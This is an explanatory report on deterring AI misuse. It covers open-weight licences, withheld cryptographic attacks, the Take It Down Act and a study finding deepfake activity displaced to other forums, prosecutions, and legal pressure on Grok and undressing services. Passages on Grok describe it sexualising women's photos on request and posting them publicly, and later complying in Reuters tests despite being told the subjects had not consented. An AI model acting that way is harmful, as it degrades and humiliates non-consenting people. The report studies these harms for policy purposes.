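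More than 300 researchers and other professionals signed a statement condemning Kilcher's deployment of the bots. They accepted that there could be good reasons to train a model on hateful text, such as learning to detect it, but thought deceiving the board's users could not be justified. Kilcher called the project a prank. The statement came after the bots had finished posting, and copies of the model remained available elsewhere. The condemnation may have discouraged other researchers from similar stunts, but there is no good way to measure that effect.

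### Licences that forbid harmful uses

Some developers try to turn such norms into contracts. In 2022 the image generator Stable Diffusion and the language model BLOOM came with "responsible AI" licences, which let anyone download the model but forbid uses such as exploiting children or harassing people. Anyone who distributes a modified version must pass on the same restrictions. Meta's Llama models have a separate list of prohibited uses.

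There is little evidence that anyone enforces the harmful-use clauses in open-weight model licences, and no court appears to have ruled against a person for breaking them. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted a Llama model, although Meta's terms banned military use. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it could not recall the model and announced no legal action.

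In principle, a licence can have legal force. In 2008 a US appeals court held that the author of freely available software could sue for copyright infringement when a user ignored the licence's conditions. Whether copyright protects a model's parameters is less clear, because a training process generates them automatically. Unlike a pirated copy of Cobalt Strike, a copy of an open-weight model is usually lawful, so to enforce its licence the developer has to find out how someone is using the model in private.

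The licences probably matter most to businesses with lawyers and something to lose. A fraudster who already ignores the criminal law has no obvious reason to obey a licence. Websites can also cite the licences when they remove a model.

### Withholding attacks on cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had made the discoveries while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They are not publishing the methods or the exact timing of the discoveries, and they are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping others develop similar attacks.

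In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use. The different treatment in December follows the usual logic of coordinated disclosure, in which researchers keep an attack secret while people still depend on the system it breaks.

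The usual procedure fits this case poorly because no single maker can issue a patch for a weakness in mathematics. Organisations everywhere have to move to different algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish their own move in the first half of 2027. They have not set a public date for releasing the methods, so outside cryptographers have no deadline to rely on.

Telling one government about a flaw first also raises a problem of trust, because people in many countries use the same cryptography and an intelligence agency could exploit the flaw before they replace it. There is no public evidence that this has happened. Goerzen and Coleman describe a similar objection from activist hackers, who argued that reporting flaws to the authorities could make some people less safe.

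Secrecy is unlikely to work for long. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so others may too, and they can now tell from the announcement that there is something to find. Even this limited disclosure did some harm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research, and that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries. Withholding the methods is meant to gain time for the switch, but it is too early to know how much time it has gained.

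### One defector and many gatekeepers

Norms may seem a weak defence, because an anonymous criminal has little reputation to protect. Software is also easy to copy, so one person who breaks the norm can undo everyone else's restraint. If 20 groups can each build a dangerous model, and each independently has a 95% chance of holding it back, the chance that at least one releases its model is about 64%. With five groups, it is about 23%.

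The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call a version of this problem the "unilateralist's curse". Even if every group means well, the one that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to act, and its decision affects everyone. But this assumes that the groups decide independently. Leahy talked to other researchers before deciding, and those conversations led him to keep his model private.

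In the AI cases, the people with reputations at stake were not the ones who held back. Gokaslan, Cohen and Kilcher all acted under their own names, while DeepNude's anonymous maker withdrew the app. Gokaslan and Cohen, the two Brown graduates, sincerely disagreed with other researchers about what responsible researchers should do, and Kilcher had an audience that liked provocation. Three famous cases cannot establish a pattern, but they show that a reputation does not ensure restraint when a profession has not agreed on its rules.

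Breaking these norms also does more lasting damage with open-weight models than with most software flaws. If someone publishes a flaw early, the maker can still patch it, and the attack becomes less useful as people update, but nobody can patch a model on another person's computer. Security researchers usually need to keep a flaw secret for weeks or months, whereas developers worried about an open-weight model may have to hold it back until other defences are ready.

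The main reply is that norms also influence organisations that can refuse to help. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) points out that the business, not the engineer, often decides whether to build a tool at all. *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (2022) notes that employers constrain what developers can do, and that voluntary AI codes have few means of enforcement. An engineer's objections therefore matter more if managers share them or fear losing staff. The most capable models require more computing power than most individuals can afford, so a few employers can prevent a release that many of their staff could not prevent on their own.

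Hosts and payment companies can hinder misuse even when offenders have no moral qualms. GitHub removed DeepNude's code, and Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan. PayPal closed booters' accounts, which made it harder to buy from them. In 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies. These measures deter misuse by making it harder, which is called deterrence by denial. The companies may be protecting their reputations or avoiding legal trouble as much as following a norm.

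Criminals also enforce norms among themselves, but with different aims. The forums that banned ransomware advertising did so mainly to protect themselves from the police, and some hackers' contempt for unskilled people who rely on AI has more to do with status than with harm to victims.

Gatekeepers have much more power over a business that needs to find and charge customers than over someone who already has a copy of a tool and uses it at home, or who shares it free through a network with no central host.

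## The US Take It Down Act and the closure of MrDeepfakes

On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, the first federal law against publishing sexual deepfakes. On 5 May MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known websites for sharing them, shut down after a company it relied on stopped serving it. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) found that deepfake activity then rose on three other sites. The study is the closest thing to an experiment on a law aimed at AI misuse, although it tests the effect of the law's announcement more than that of its enforcement.

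### What the Act punishes

The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent in February 2025, and the House passed it by 409 votes to 2, according to Law360's *Ohio Man First To Be Convicted Under Anti-Revenge Porn Law*. President Trump signed it on 19 May, and its criminal provisions took effect immediately. They cover real intimate images as well as fakes, which the Act calls "digital forgeries".

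The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish a sexual deepfake of someone, but not to make one and keep it private. *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, sets out what prosecutors must prove to convict someone of publishing one. The image must appear to show an identifiable adult in a sexually explicit way, without that person's consent, and must not be a matter of public concern. The poster must also have meant to cause harm or actually caused it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the person shown is a child. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime.

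By 2023, before the Act passed, 48 states had some kind of law against sharing intimate images without consent, and New York's covered deepfakes. Ohio still has no law specifically about deepfakes. For some offenders, the Act therefore added the threat of federal prosecution to an existing threat of state prosecution, which makes a large change in behaviour less likely.

Since 19 May 2026, a separate part of the Act has required websites and apps that host users' posts to give people a way to report these images. These platforms must remove a reported image and any copies within 48 hours, as Hays Post's *FTC* (2026) explains. The Justice Department prosecutes people who publish the images, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, enforces the duty on platforms. Removal is a form of deterrence by denial, because someone who wants to humiliate a victim achieves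 less if the image disappears within two days.

Free-speech advocates expect people to misuse the deadline to get lawful material removed (Cole, 2026, *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). A platform has a reason to delete an image before checking it, since it risks a penalty only for leaving the image up.

### Why MrDeepfakes closed

MrDeepfakes itself grew out of Reddit's ban on its main deepfake forum, and opened a week after that ban, in 2018. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite earlier research that counted 1,880 contributors and 48,734 posts on MrDeepfakes.

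The site's closing notice said that a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service. The timing suggests a connection with the Act, but nobody has confirmed one. *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (Cole, 2026) says the site closed after an investigation by the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation, Der Spiegel and the research group Bellingcat. The provider may have feared the new law or bad publicity, and the site's operators may have feared exposure. The closure is therefore weak evidence that the Act deterred anyone, but users did lose access to a popular site.

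### Three forums over 48 weeks

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro collected posts from 1 November 2024 to 30 September 2025. They treated the House vote and the closure as one event because the two were only a week apart. They used the date of the vote, since Trump had already indicated that he would sign the bill. This gave them 23 weeks of data after the event.

The researchers named only one of the three sites, to avoid sending visitors to the others. Website A is a large forum with a subforum for deepfakes, whose rules allow only deepfakes of adults with some public profile. On Website B, users upload sexual images and tag them by category, including "AI-generated", "Fakes" and "Celebrities". The third site is 4chan, where the researchers sampled a board on which people ask others to find or make sexual images. In a random sample of 1,000 opening posts there, 86.1% were requests for deepfakes.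 Most of the intended victims seemed to be private individuals, whom the posters often described as girlfriends, wives, co-workers or classmates.

For each deepfake series, the researchers built a synthetic control from other sexual subforums on the same site, on subjects such as professional models, particular fetishes or, on 4chan, drawn pornography. Using the same site helps because a general rise in visitors or a technical fault should affect both the deepfake subforum and its comparison.

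The table shows the average weekly difference between the actual count and the synthetic control after the event. "New contributors" are people who had not posted in the previous two months. 4chan's users are mostly anonymous, so there is no count of new contributors for that site.

| Series | Average weekly gap | Rank in placebo test | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, posts on the request board | +3,294 | 1st of 10 | 0.100 |
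| Website A, deepfake posts | +737 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, new contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" posts | +103 | 1st of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, new "AI-generated" contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes" posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" posts | −65 | 8th of 48 | 0.167 |

The increases differ greatly in relative size. Website A's deepfake subforum averaged about 1,570 posts a week over the whole study, so an increase of 737 is 47% of that average. The increase is about 32% on 4chan's request board and 11% in Website B's "AI-generated" category. The 4chan figure includes replies as well as new requests.

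Two of Website B's categories showed no significant change. Posts tagged "Fakes" kept rising at about the rate the synthetic control predicted. Posts tagged "Celebrities" fell below their synthetic control, but several unrelated categories diverged from their own controls by more. Users choose the tags, so some may have kept posting the same images without the "Celebrities" or "Fakes" tags. Adding up the gaps between actual and predicted posts across categories can't check this, because one post can carry several tags.

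Website A ignores removal requests, and its registration and hosting records point to Belize. Website B generally removes material on request. Website A had the larger relative increase, as one would expect if people were moving to sites where their posts would stay up, but two sites are too few to establish a pattern.

### Placebo tests and the 4chan result

To check whether the gaps could be due to chance, the researchers ran placebo tests, repeating the procedure on each unrelated subforum as if the event had affected it.

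They ranked the results by the ratio of the squared error after the event to the squared error before it. If a synthetic control misses the true count by 10 posts a week before the event and by 50 afterwards, the squared errors are 100 and 2,500, and the ratio is 25. Squaring gives more weight to large misses, and dividing by the earlier error prevents a result from ranking high just because its synthetic control was always poor. For Website A's deepfake posts the ratio was 79, so the typical miss became about nine times as large. None of the 26 unrelated subforums in that test had a higher ratio.

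The p-value is the rank divided by the number of series, so ranking first among 27 series gives 1/27, or 0.037. On 4chan, only nine unrelated boards had suitable data, so the p-value could not be lower than 1/10, however large the effect. Getting below the conventional threshold of 0.05 would have required at least 21 series. The researchers still mark the 4chan result as significant because it reached the lowest possible value. That standard is generous, since the request board would rank first one time in ten if all ten boards were equally likely to do so.

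Five first places in seven placebo tests are hard to attribute to luck. But these tests cannot detect another cause that affected deepfakes and not other pornography.

### Other explanations for the growth

The most obvious such cause is that image and video generators were improving and attracting more users in 2025, which would increase AI-made pornography but not posts about professional models. The synthetic control accounts for any difference in growth before the vote, but not for an acceleration afterwards. This matters most for Website B, where the "AI-generated" tag covers anything made with AI and could include images of people who do not exist.

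Faster growth could also hide a deterrent effect. If better tools would have added 1,000 posts a week to Website A's deepfake subforum, but fear of the law prevented 263 of them, the study would still show a gap of 737. The results make a large fall in activity on these sites very unlikely, but they do not rule out the possibility that the Act slowed growth.

Growth on Website A also started too early to be a response to the House vote. Its deepfake subforum began to pull away from the synthetic control in mid-March, about six weeks before the vote, and the gap was obvious by mid-April. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users may have anticipated the Take It Down Act, which the Senate had passed in February. Another possible cause is Britain's Online Safety Act, which required many websites to complete a risk assessment of illegal content by 16 March. If that made other sites more cautious,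 some users may have moved to one that ignored regulators.

The researchers reran the analysis with 16 March as the starting date. The gap in posts rose slightly, from 737 to 763 a week, and the gap in new contributors fell from 111 to 103. This shows that the growth does not depend on the choice of date, but not what caused it. The simplest reading is that deepfake posting on Website A was already rising and the American events did not stop it.

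The 4chan data have a different problem, because the site was offline from 14 to 25 April and came back only three days before the vote. All its boards lost traffic, so the synthetic control accounts for the outage itself, but not for boards recovering at different speeds. Posting did not return to its earlier trend until about 19 May. The request board was below its synthetic control before the outage and moved above it afterwards.

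The Act may also have affected the comparison subforums on Website A. It covers real intimate images, and some of these subforums collect material from paid accounts, which people may have posted without permission. If the Act made those users more cautious, the synthetic control would fall and the growth in deepfakes would look larger than it was.

Finally, the study cannot separate the effects of the vote and the closure. They could have worked in opposite directions, with the Act discouraging some people while the closure sent others to new sites. Civitai's ban on models of real people, also in May 2025, may also have moved some activity.

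### How much of the growth was displacement

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure mainly moved activity from one site to another. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the number of posts on each site and did not follow individual users.

Former MrDeepfakes contributors probably cannot account for all the growth. The site's 48,734 posts over seven years average about 134 a week, less than a fifth of the gap on Website A alone. That gap also implies about 2,560 extra new contributors over 23 weeks, more than the 1,880 previously counted on MrDeepfakes. These comparisons are rough, because the sites' posts differ and someone who returns after two months counts as new again. People who had only watched videos on MrDeepfakes may also have begun posting elsewhere.

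The researchers compare their results with what followed FOSTA and SESTA, two American laws of 2018 that targeted websites carrying advertising for sex trafficking. Two large sex advertising sites stopped operating within two weeks of Congress passing the laws. A 2022 study by Zeng, Danaher and Smith found no apparent effect on prostitution arrests or violence against women. Within months, advertisements and visits had increased on foreign sites outside American jurisdiction.

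In both cases a law and a site closure came at almost the same time, and activity grew elsewhere. The comparison is imperfect, because sex advertisers have to be easy for customers to find, so losing a well-known site should have hurt them more than it hurts people who swap deepfakes for free. If even advertisers could rebuild their market abroad, closing one deepfake site was unlikely to achieve much.

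### A law that nobody had yet enforced

The new penalties were in force for most of the 23 weeks after the vote, but people who posted deepfakes had seen almost nobody punished. The first person convicted under the Act, whom the FBI arrested in June 2025, did not plead guilty until April 2026. The Act's removal requirement took effect nearly eight months after the data ended. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no evidence that any of the three sites was taking down deepfakes during the study.

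In Becker's terms, Congress had raised the penalty without visibly changing the probability of punishment. Research on ordinary crime predicts that this will have little effect. The study is therefore a good test of whether a widely reported vote and the loss of a famous site are enough to deter people, and it found that they were not. It provides much less evidence about the effect of regular arrests or a working removal system.

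### Forum users who know the law

Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) found in *It Takes a Forum* that many users had heard of the Act and were not worried, so a lack of awareness does not fully explain the weak response. They analysed 282,154 posts from a 4chan community devoted to sexual deepfakes and 78,308 posts and comments from Reddit, all from June to November 2025.

In October 2025, a user asked whether anyone had been arrested under the new American law. Another replied that nobody had, and that people were posting celebrity deepfakes every day. The FBI had made its first arrest four months earlier, but the exchange shows that these users judged their risk by whether they knew of any arrests.

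Others looked for loopholes. A British user claimed in August that AI pornography of celebrities was still legal in the UK. He was wrong about sharing it, since sharing intimate images without consent, including fakes, has been an offence in England and Wales since January 2024. Some experienced members said they used private groups on an encrypted messaging app because that "isn't technically covered in the law". The Act does not define publishing, so it is unclear whether they were right.

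The move to private groups is a response to the law, though not the one Congress wanted. An image in a closed group reaches fewer strangers than one on a public board, which may reduce the harm to some victims, but it is also much harder for victims, police or researchers to find.

These conversations support only limited conclusions. Medeiros and colleagues quote examples but do not report how many users discussed the law or what share dismissed it. Anyone the Act had frightened off would have stopped posting, so the forum's remaining members were bound to seem unafraid. The data also begin after the Act took effect, so they cannot show whether attitudes changed.

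More than 95% of the 4chan posts carried no username, and users complained that moderators left rule-breakers alone. Posters are less anonymous than they appear, because 4chan records their IP addresses and police can request them. But investigators have to choose which of many thousands of posts to pursue, so the risk from any one post remains small.

The Act also leaves out much of the community, because it applies to people who publish deepfakes and the platforms that host them, but not to those who ask for images, teach others or build the tools. Medeiros and colleagues think this is a serious gap. Of 71 named users who began posting deepfakes during the study, 40 had previously interacted with someone who gave instructions or advice. This contact may not have caused them to start posting, since people who already want to make deepfakes are likely to seek help. Named users are also a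 small and unusually committed group. But if teachers do bring in new offenders, a law that punishes only publication will not reach an important source of them.

### The first prosecutions

James Strahler, from Columbus, Ohio, became the first person convicted under the Act when he pleaded guilty on 7 April 2026, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio (*Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*). He had harassed at least six women between December 2024 and June 2025 with real and fake nude images and threats of rape. He sent one victim's colleagues a fake video of her and demanded nude photographs from victims' mothers. He also posted AI-generated sexual images of boys from his community.

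In September 2026 a judge sentenced him to 15 years. He had also admitted cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, which probably account for most of the sentence, so its length is a poor guide to the Act's own penalties.

Strahler's case also shows that arresting someone may not deter him. Cole reports that local police charged Strahler with misdemeanours in January 2025 and again in April, and that he kept harassing women after his release. The Act took effect in May, and more women came forward in June. Despite the earlier charges and the new law, he stopped only once he was in custody.

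The next known case began in May 2026, when federal agents arrested two men, aged 51 and 20, in New Jersey and Texas. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York alleges in *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* that, since the Act took effect, the men had together published at least 473 albums of sexual deepfakes showing about 140 women. The older man's albums had drawn millions of views. If prosecutors are right, both men posted openly for about a year after publishing such material became a federal crime. Each faces up to two years in prison if convicted.

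### Seizures and the removal duty

In June 2026 US authorities seized two domains that had published hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes of famous women, the first such seizure under the Take It Down Act. Italian police had reported the site to the Americans, who used the Budapest Convention to share evidence with France. French police then arrested a suspect in Nice on French charges. The authorities also seized cryptocurrency, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Jersey. The case supports Hui and colleagues' view that the Convention's force comes from cooperation between countries.

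In September, Manhattan's district attorney, Alvin Bragg, announced a larger seizure under state law. His office had taken 12 websites with sexual deepfakes of about 1,200 people, most of them public figures, in what it believes was the largest operation of its kind. Bragg said he could act against any such site that people can reach from Manhattan. If so, a foreign server would be less of an obstacle to taking a site down, though not to arresting its owner.

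These operations make it more likely that someone who runs a deepfake site will lose it. They are less of a threat to the people who upload to it, unless police use the seized records to find them, as they did with booter customers. Seized sites may also return under new addresses, as many booters did. The announcements of the deepfake seizures give numbers of images, victims and domains, but do not show whether posting fell or moved elsewhere.

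The FTC has so far relied on warnings and victims' reports. In May 2026 it wrote to a dozen websites about their new duty and opened a site where victims can report platforms that fail to comply. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (September 2026) tells people to use the site if an image is still up after 48 hours. The agency does not appear to have sued a platform under the Act yet. Medeiros and colleagues warn that relying on a single agency risks selective enforcement.

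The duty will probably work best on large platforms with American offices and advertisers. Website A had no formal way to request removal when Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied it, and it is unclear which country's courts could compel it to create one. 4chan explains how to make a request under the Act, but its posts disappear within days. By the time anyone processes a request, the image may be gone from the site and other users may have saved it.

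Platforms also face images designed to be less explicit. Cole describes a wave of altered pictures on X showing female public figures in more revealing clothes than they wore, or with changed bodies, often without full nudity. There is no evidence that the Act caused this trend. But pictures that show neither nudity nor a sexual act fall outside its definition of an intimate image, so people can post them without breaking this law, and platforms have no duty under it to remove them.

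## Legal pressure on Grok and on commercial undressing services

The Take It Down Act punishes people who publish sexual deepfakes, but not the companies whose tools make them. Other laws and lawsuits target those suppliers, some of which are much easier to find than others. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has offices, investors and a publicly known owner, and its chatbot Grok is part of the social network X. Undressing services are websites, apps or bots that turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a sexual deepfake. Their owners often stay anonymous and can reopen at a new address.

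xAI restricted Grok within weeks of a public outcry. Most of the leading undressing services were still online on 2 December 2026, the day a European Union ban on them took effect.

### Sexual images on X

In late December 2025, many X users began replying to women's photographs with requests for Grok to undress them. Grok edited the picture and posted the result in the same thread, where the woman and her followers could see it. *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, describes threads of increasingly vulgar requests, in which users asked Grok to shrink a woman's clothes, spread her legs or put the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein in the background.

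The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 of Grok's images that it had produced about 3 million sexualised ones in 11 days. The New York Times estimated at least 1.8 million in nine days. Both totals include pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as well as more explicit ones, and neither shows how many of the people had consented.

ISD counted more than 428,000 posts between November 2025 and 1 April 2026 that asked Grok to change a woman's clothing or appearance, most of them from the end of December to 11 January. ISD used a keyword search, which misses requests in unusual wording and includes requests that Grok refused, so the count is more useful for the trend than for the total.

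### xAI's restrictions and later tests

On 9 January 2026 xAI limited image generation on X to paying users, which reduced the number of people who could misuse it, but paying users still could. On 14 January it added safeguards against undressing edits for all users, including paying ones. It also said it would block images of real people in bikinis or underwear in countries where such images are illegal.

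After that, Grok appears to have stopped complying with the public requests that ISD examined. Users still posted more than 33,000 requests in February and 15,000 in March. The decline is consistent with deterrence by denial, in which people gradually give up on a tool that refuses their requests. But requests had already peaked by 11 January, before the stronger safeguards, so fading novelty and the restriction to paying users probably explain part of the decline. Some of the images from December were still on X in late March.

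Tests by Reuters reporters showed that xAI had mainly fixed the problem in those public threads, where it was most visible, and that safeguards elsewhere were much weaker. The reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another, and told it that the people in them had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and for 29 of 43 in late January. Rival chatbots refused similar requests. The test was small and the reporters were trying to make Grok fail, so these rates do not describe ordinary use.

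*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites reporting by Wired that people had also used ChatGPT and Gemini to edit photos of women to show them in bikinis. However, neither chatbot automatically posted the edited pictures under the victim's own photograph.

### Law, publicity or the threat of a block

Publicity came before most of the formal legal action. In ISD's sample, posts with news coverage of sexual deepfakes rose from 3,307 in December to 18,510 in January. Publicity may have made the abuse worse at first by showing people that Grok would produce such images.

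xAI's first restriction, on 9 January, came before the main official measures. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the next two days. On 12 January Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X, and the European Commission followed on 26 January. Biometric Update reports that 37 American state attorneys general took action against xAI, by Wired's count, and that 35 of them signed an open letter demanding stronger safeguards.

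No regulator had fined xAI over the images when it made the changes, so any effect the law had came from the expectation of a penalty. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and can ask a court to have a service blocked in Britain. British ministers had said publicly that they would support a block, and that threat became more credible after Indonesia and Malaysia acted.

The best evidence that the law mattered is that xAI's 14 January policy limited one restriction to places where the images were illegal. But publicity, blocks and investigations all came within a few days, and no similar chatbot faced only one of them, so it is impossible to say which had the largest effect. Together they probably caused the restrictions, because xAI had allowed the edits until the outcry and it is hard to see another reason for such a sudden change.

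The threat of punishing users explains much less. In England and Wales, sharing such an image was already illegal, but the offence of creating one was not yet in force. Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) explains that Parliament had passed that offence in 2025 and that the Grok controversy prompted the government to bring it into force. The offence covers people who request an image as well as those who make one. By the time it took effect, xAI had already introduced its main restrictions.

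In Becker's terms, xAI differed from an anonymous operator mainly in its higher probability of punishment, because regulators knew who owned Grok, where to send their letters and how to block users' access to it.

### San Francisco's lawsuit

In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 undressing websites. By February 2026 the city had sued the operators of 22, according to *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, 2026). Chiu said he was surprised that nobody else had gone after these sites. Victims can rarely sue for themselves, because it is almost impossible to tell which website made a particular image.

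Even finding the defendants was slow. Eighteen months after the suit began, the city had served papers on eight of them and was still trying to serve another. Two had settled, and Chiu expected default judgments against at least three more. A court can grant a default judgment when a defendant does not respond, but enforcing it against a company abroad can be hard.

Chiu said that 11 of the websites his office first targeted had shut down, "at least in California". This shows that some operators respond to legal pressure, but a site that blocks only Californians can keep its customers elsewhere.

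Traffic to the leading sites did not fall while the lawsuit was under way. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found that ten of them received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. Clothoff, one of the best-known services, had 1.98 million visits to its main address that month, more than twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025. These figures give no sign that the lawsuit reduced demand across the market, though traffic might have grown faster without it.

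### Why the traffic counts do not form a trend

Several organisations have measured the market since 2023, and their totals differ widely. The table includes an earlier count, cited by ISD, from Graphika, a company that analyses social networks.

| Period | What the researchers counted | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One month in 2023 | Unique visitors to 34 providers (Graphika) | Over 24 million |
| October 2025 | Visits to ten leading sites (Indicator) | Over 10 million |
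| December 2025 to March 2026 | Average monthly unique visitors to 181 sites (ISD) | 40.1 million |
| December 2025 to February 2026 | Visits to the top ten of those 181 sites (ISD) | 161 million, or about 54 million a month |
| October 2026 | Visits to the ten most-visited sites (Indicator) | Over 38 million |

The table's figures cover different sets of ten sites, so they don't show that visits to the top ten rose fivefold in a few months and then fell by almost a third. ISD included face-swap tools, clothes-changing tools and general image editors that lacked safeguards, as well as sites that openly advertise undressing. Some people presumably visit those editors for lawful reasons, so ISD's total overstates the number who want to undress someone.

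Visits and unique visitors are also different measures. Someone who goes to three sites twice each in a month makes six visits but counts as one unique visitor on each site, or three in the sites' combined total. The 40.1 million figure is therefore not a count of individual people.

Comparisons are harder still when services close or move to new domains, because researchers may lose track of those that move. If researchers choose a new top ten each year, sites that have grown replace those that have closed, and the total can stay high even when several closures succeed.

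The 4% rise is more informative than the gaps between the rows because Indicator compared the same ten sites on two dates. That comparison covers only six months and a small part of the market. Together, the counts show that these services still have a large audience, but not how much it has grown since 2023.

### Hosting, sign-in and advertising

Anonymous operators still depend on companies that are easy to find. Lakatos and Mantzarlis examined 85 undressing websites and found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them. If both companies refused service, nearly three-quarters of the sites would have to find other providers, at least temporarily. Visitors could sign in to 53 of the sites with a Google account.

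Some platforms also helped the services find customers. Indicator found at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 undressing tools on Facebook and Instagram after 10 September 2025, which brought its total for the year to more than 25,000. Meta, which owns both platforms, had announced action against such apps that June. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh describes networks of X accounts that promote undressing tools and says that X blocked research into the problem.

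Google promised in 2024 to remove or demote undressing sites in its search results. The Fuller Project reports that the Danish organisation Digitalt Ansvar later found Google was falling short of that promise. In ISD's data, ordinary search results still accounted for a quarter of visits to the top ten sites from December 2025 to February 2026. More than half of visits came from people going directly to the site, and social media and display advertising together brought about 6%.

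These shares suggest a limit to what search engines and advertisers could achieve. If every search visit disappeared and nobody found another route, traffic to the top ten would fall by 25%. The longer-term effect could be larger, because new customers have to discover a site, while established ones can type in its address or use a bookmark. But referrals from other websites supplied another 16% of visits, so determined newcomers could still find the sites.

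Apple and Google seem to have acted more effectively in their app stores. ISD easily found undressing apps in both stores in March 2026, but the same searches no longer returned them in June. The apps became harder to obtain, but ISD did not measure whether users gave up or moved to websites and Telegram bots.

### Payments

Many undressing services give away a few images and then charge up to $1 for each one, or about $10 to $20 for a monthly subscription. At such low prices, a few extra steps at the checkout might put off a casual customer. PayPal's action against booters had this effect, since few of the customers who could no longer pay through PayPal switched to Bitcoin.

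The services have found several ways around payment companies' rules. ISD detected signs of the payment processors Stripe, Square and PayPal, each on between 20 and 39 sites, but did not check whether the payment buttons worked. Among the 28 sites it examined more closely, ISD found some payments that looked like ordinary card purchases but went through cryptocurrency companies. This makes it harder for a bank or card network to see what the customer is buying.

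At least four of the 28 accepted Telegram Stars, a currency sold through Apple's and Google's stores. Apple and Google can therefore still handle money for undressing tools after removing the apps. Another site recruited "dealers" who took payments through their personal accounts on services such as Venmo and Revolut. It advertised earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month.

These workarounds are expensive and inconvenient for operators, and may have forced some out of business. But there seem to be no published traffic figures from before and after a payment company withdrew, so the size of the effect is unknown. Losing a service provider did close MrDeepfakes, but that was only one site, and it could not or would not find a replacement.

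Ding and colleagues sort the technologies behind these images into 11 categories, from training data and models to search engines and payment processors. They argue that acting against one site, model or app at a time becomes "whack-a-mole", because a replacement can use the rest of the system. Their categories do not show which supplier would be hardest to replace, and they recommend more research on how action against one part of the system affects the others.

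### Britain's offence for toolmakers

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in its section on *Purported intimate image generators*, creates an offence of making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply anything for use in generating fake intimate images. Prosecutors can therefore charge the person who builds or sells an undressing tool, as well as the customer who uses it.

Sources conflict on whether this offence is in force. The law firm DWF listed provisions on image generators among the changes in effect by mid-2026, but The Next Web later wrote that Britain planned its ban by the end of the year. In August the official text still marked a parallel offence, for tools that generate child sexual abuse images, as not yet in force. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), guidance for police published on 15 October, suggests that the wider offence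 was in force by then or soon would be.

The Act also places duties on large services. UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026) says that chatbots such as Grok must protect users from illegal content, including sexual deepfakes, and that platforms must remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid report. These duties are more likely to affect xAI than an anonymous operator, who can ignore a British regulator until it finds a way to block the site.

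British rules have had little visible effect on undressing sites so far. Since July 2025, websites that host pornography have had to check that visitors in Britain are adults. ISD could reach 163 undressing sites from Britain on 1 April 2026, and only two of them had measures to verify a visitor's age. Another 61 had a button for visitors to confirm that they were 18, and the remaining 100 had no age check.

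### The European Union's ban

The EU ban applies from 2 December 2026 under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act. Some accounts mistakenly date the ban to December 2027, probably because the same regulation sets 2 December 2027 as the start date for separate rules on certain "high-risk" AI systems.

According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the European Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include the ban, and the Council, which represents the member states, added it in its negotiating position of March 2026. The Grok scandal happened between those dates and may have encouraged the change, although the regulation's explanation refers more generally to the widespread use of such tools.

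The regulation covers AI systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. A company may not put a system on the EU market if it is intended to produce such material, or if such output is foreseeable and easy to reproduce and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A photo editor that removes clothes whenever a user asks could therefore be illegal even if its maker intended it for holiday pictures.

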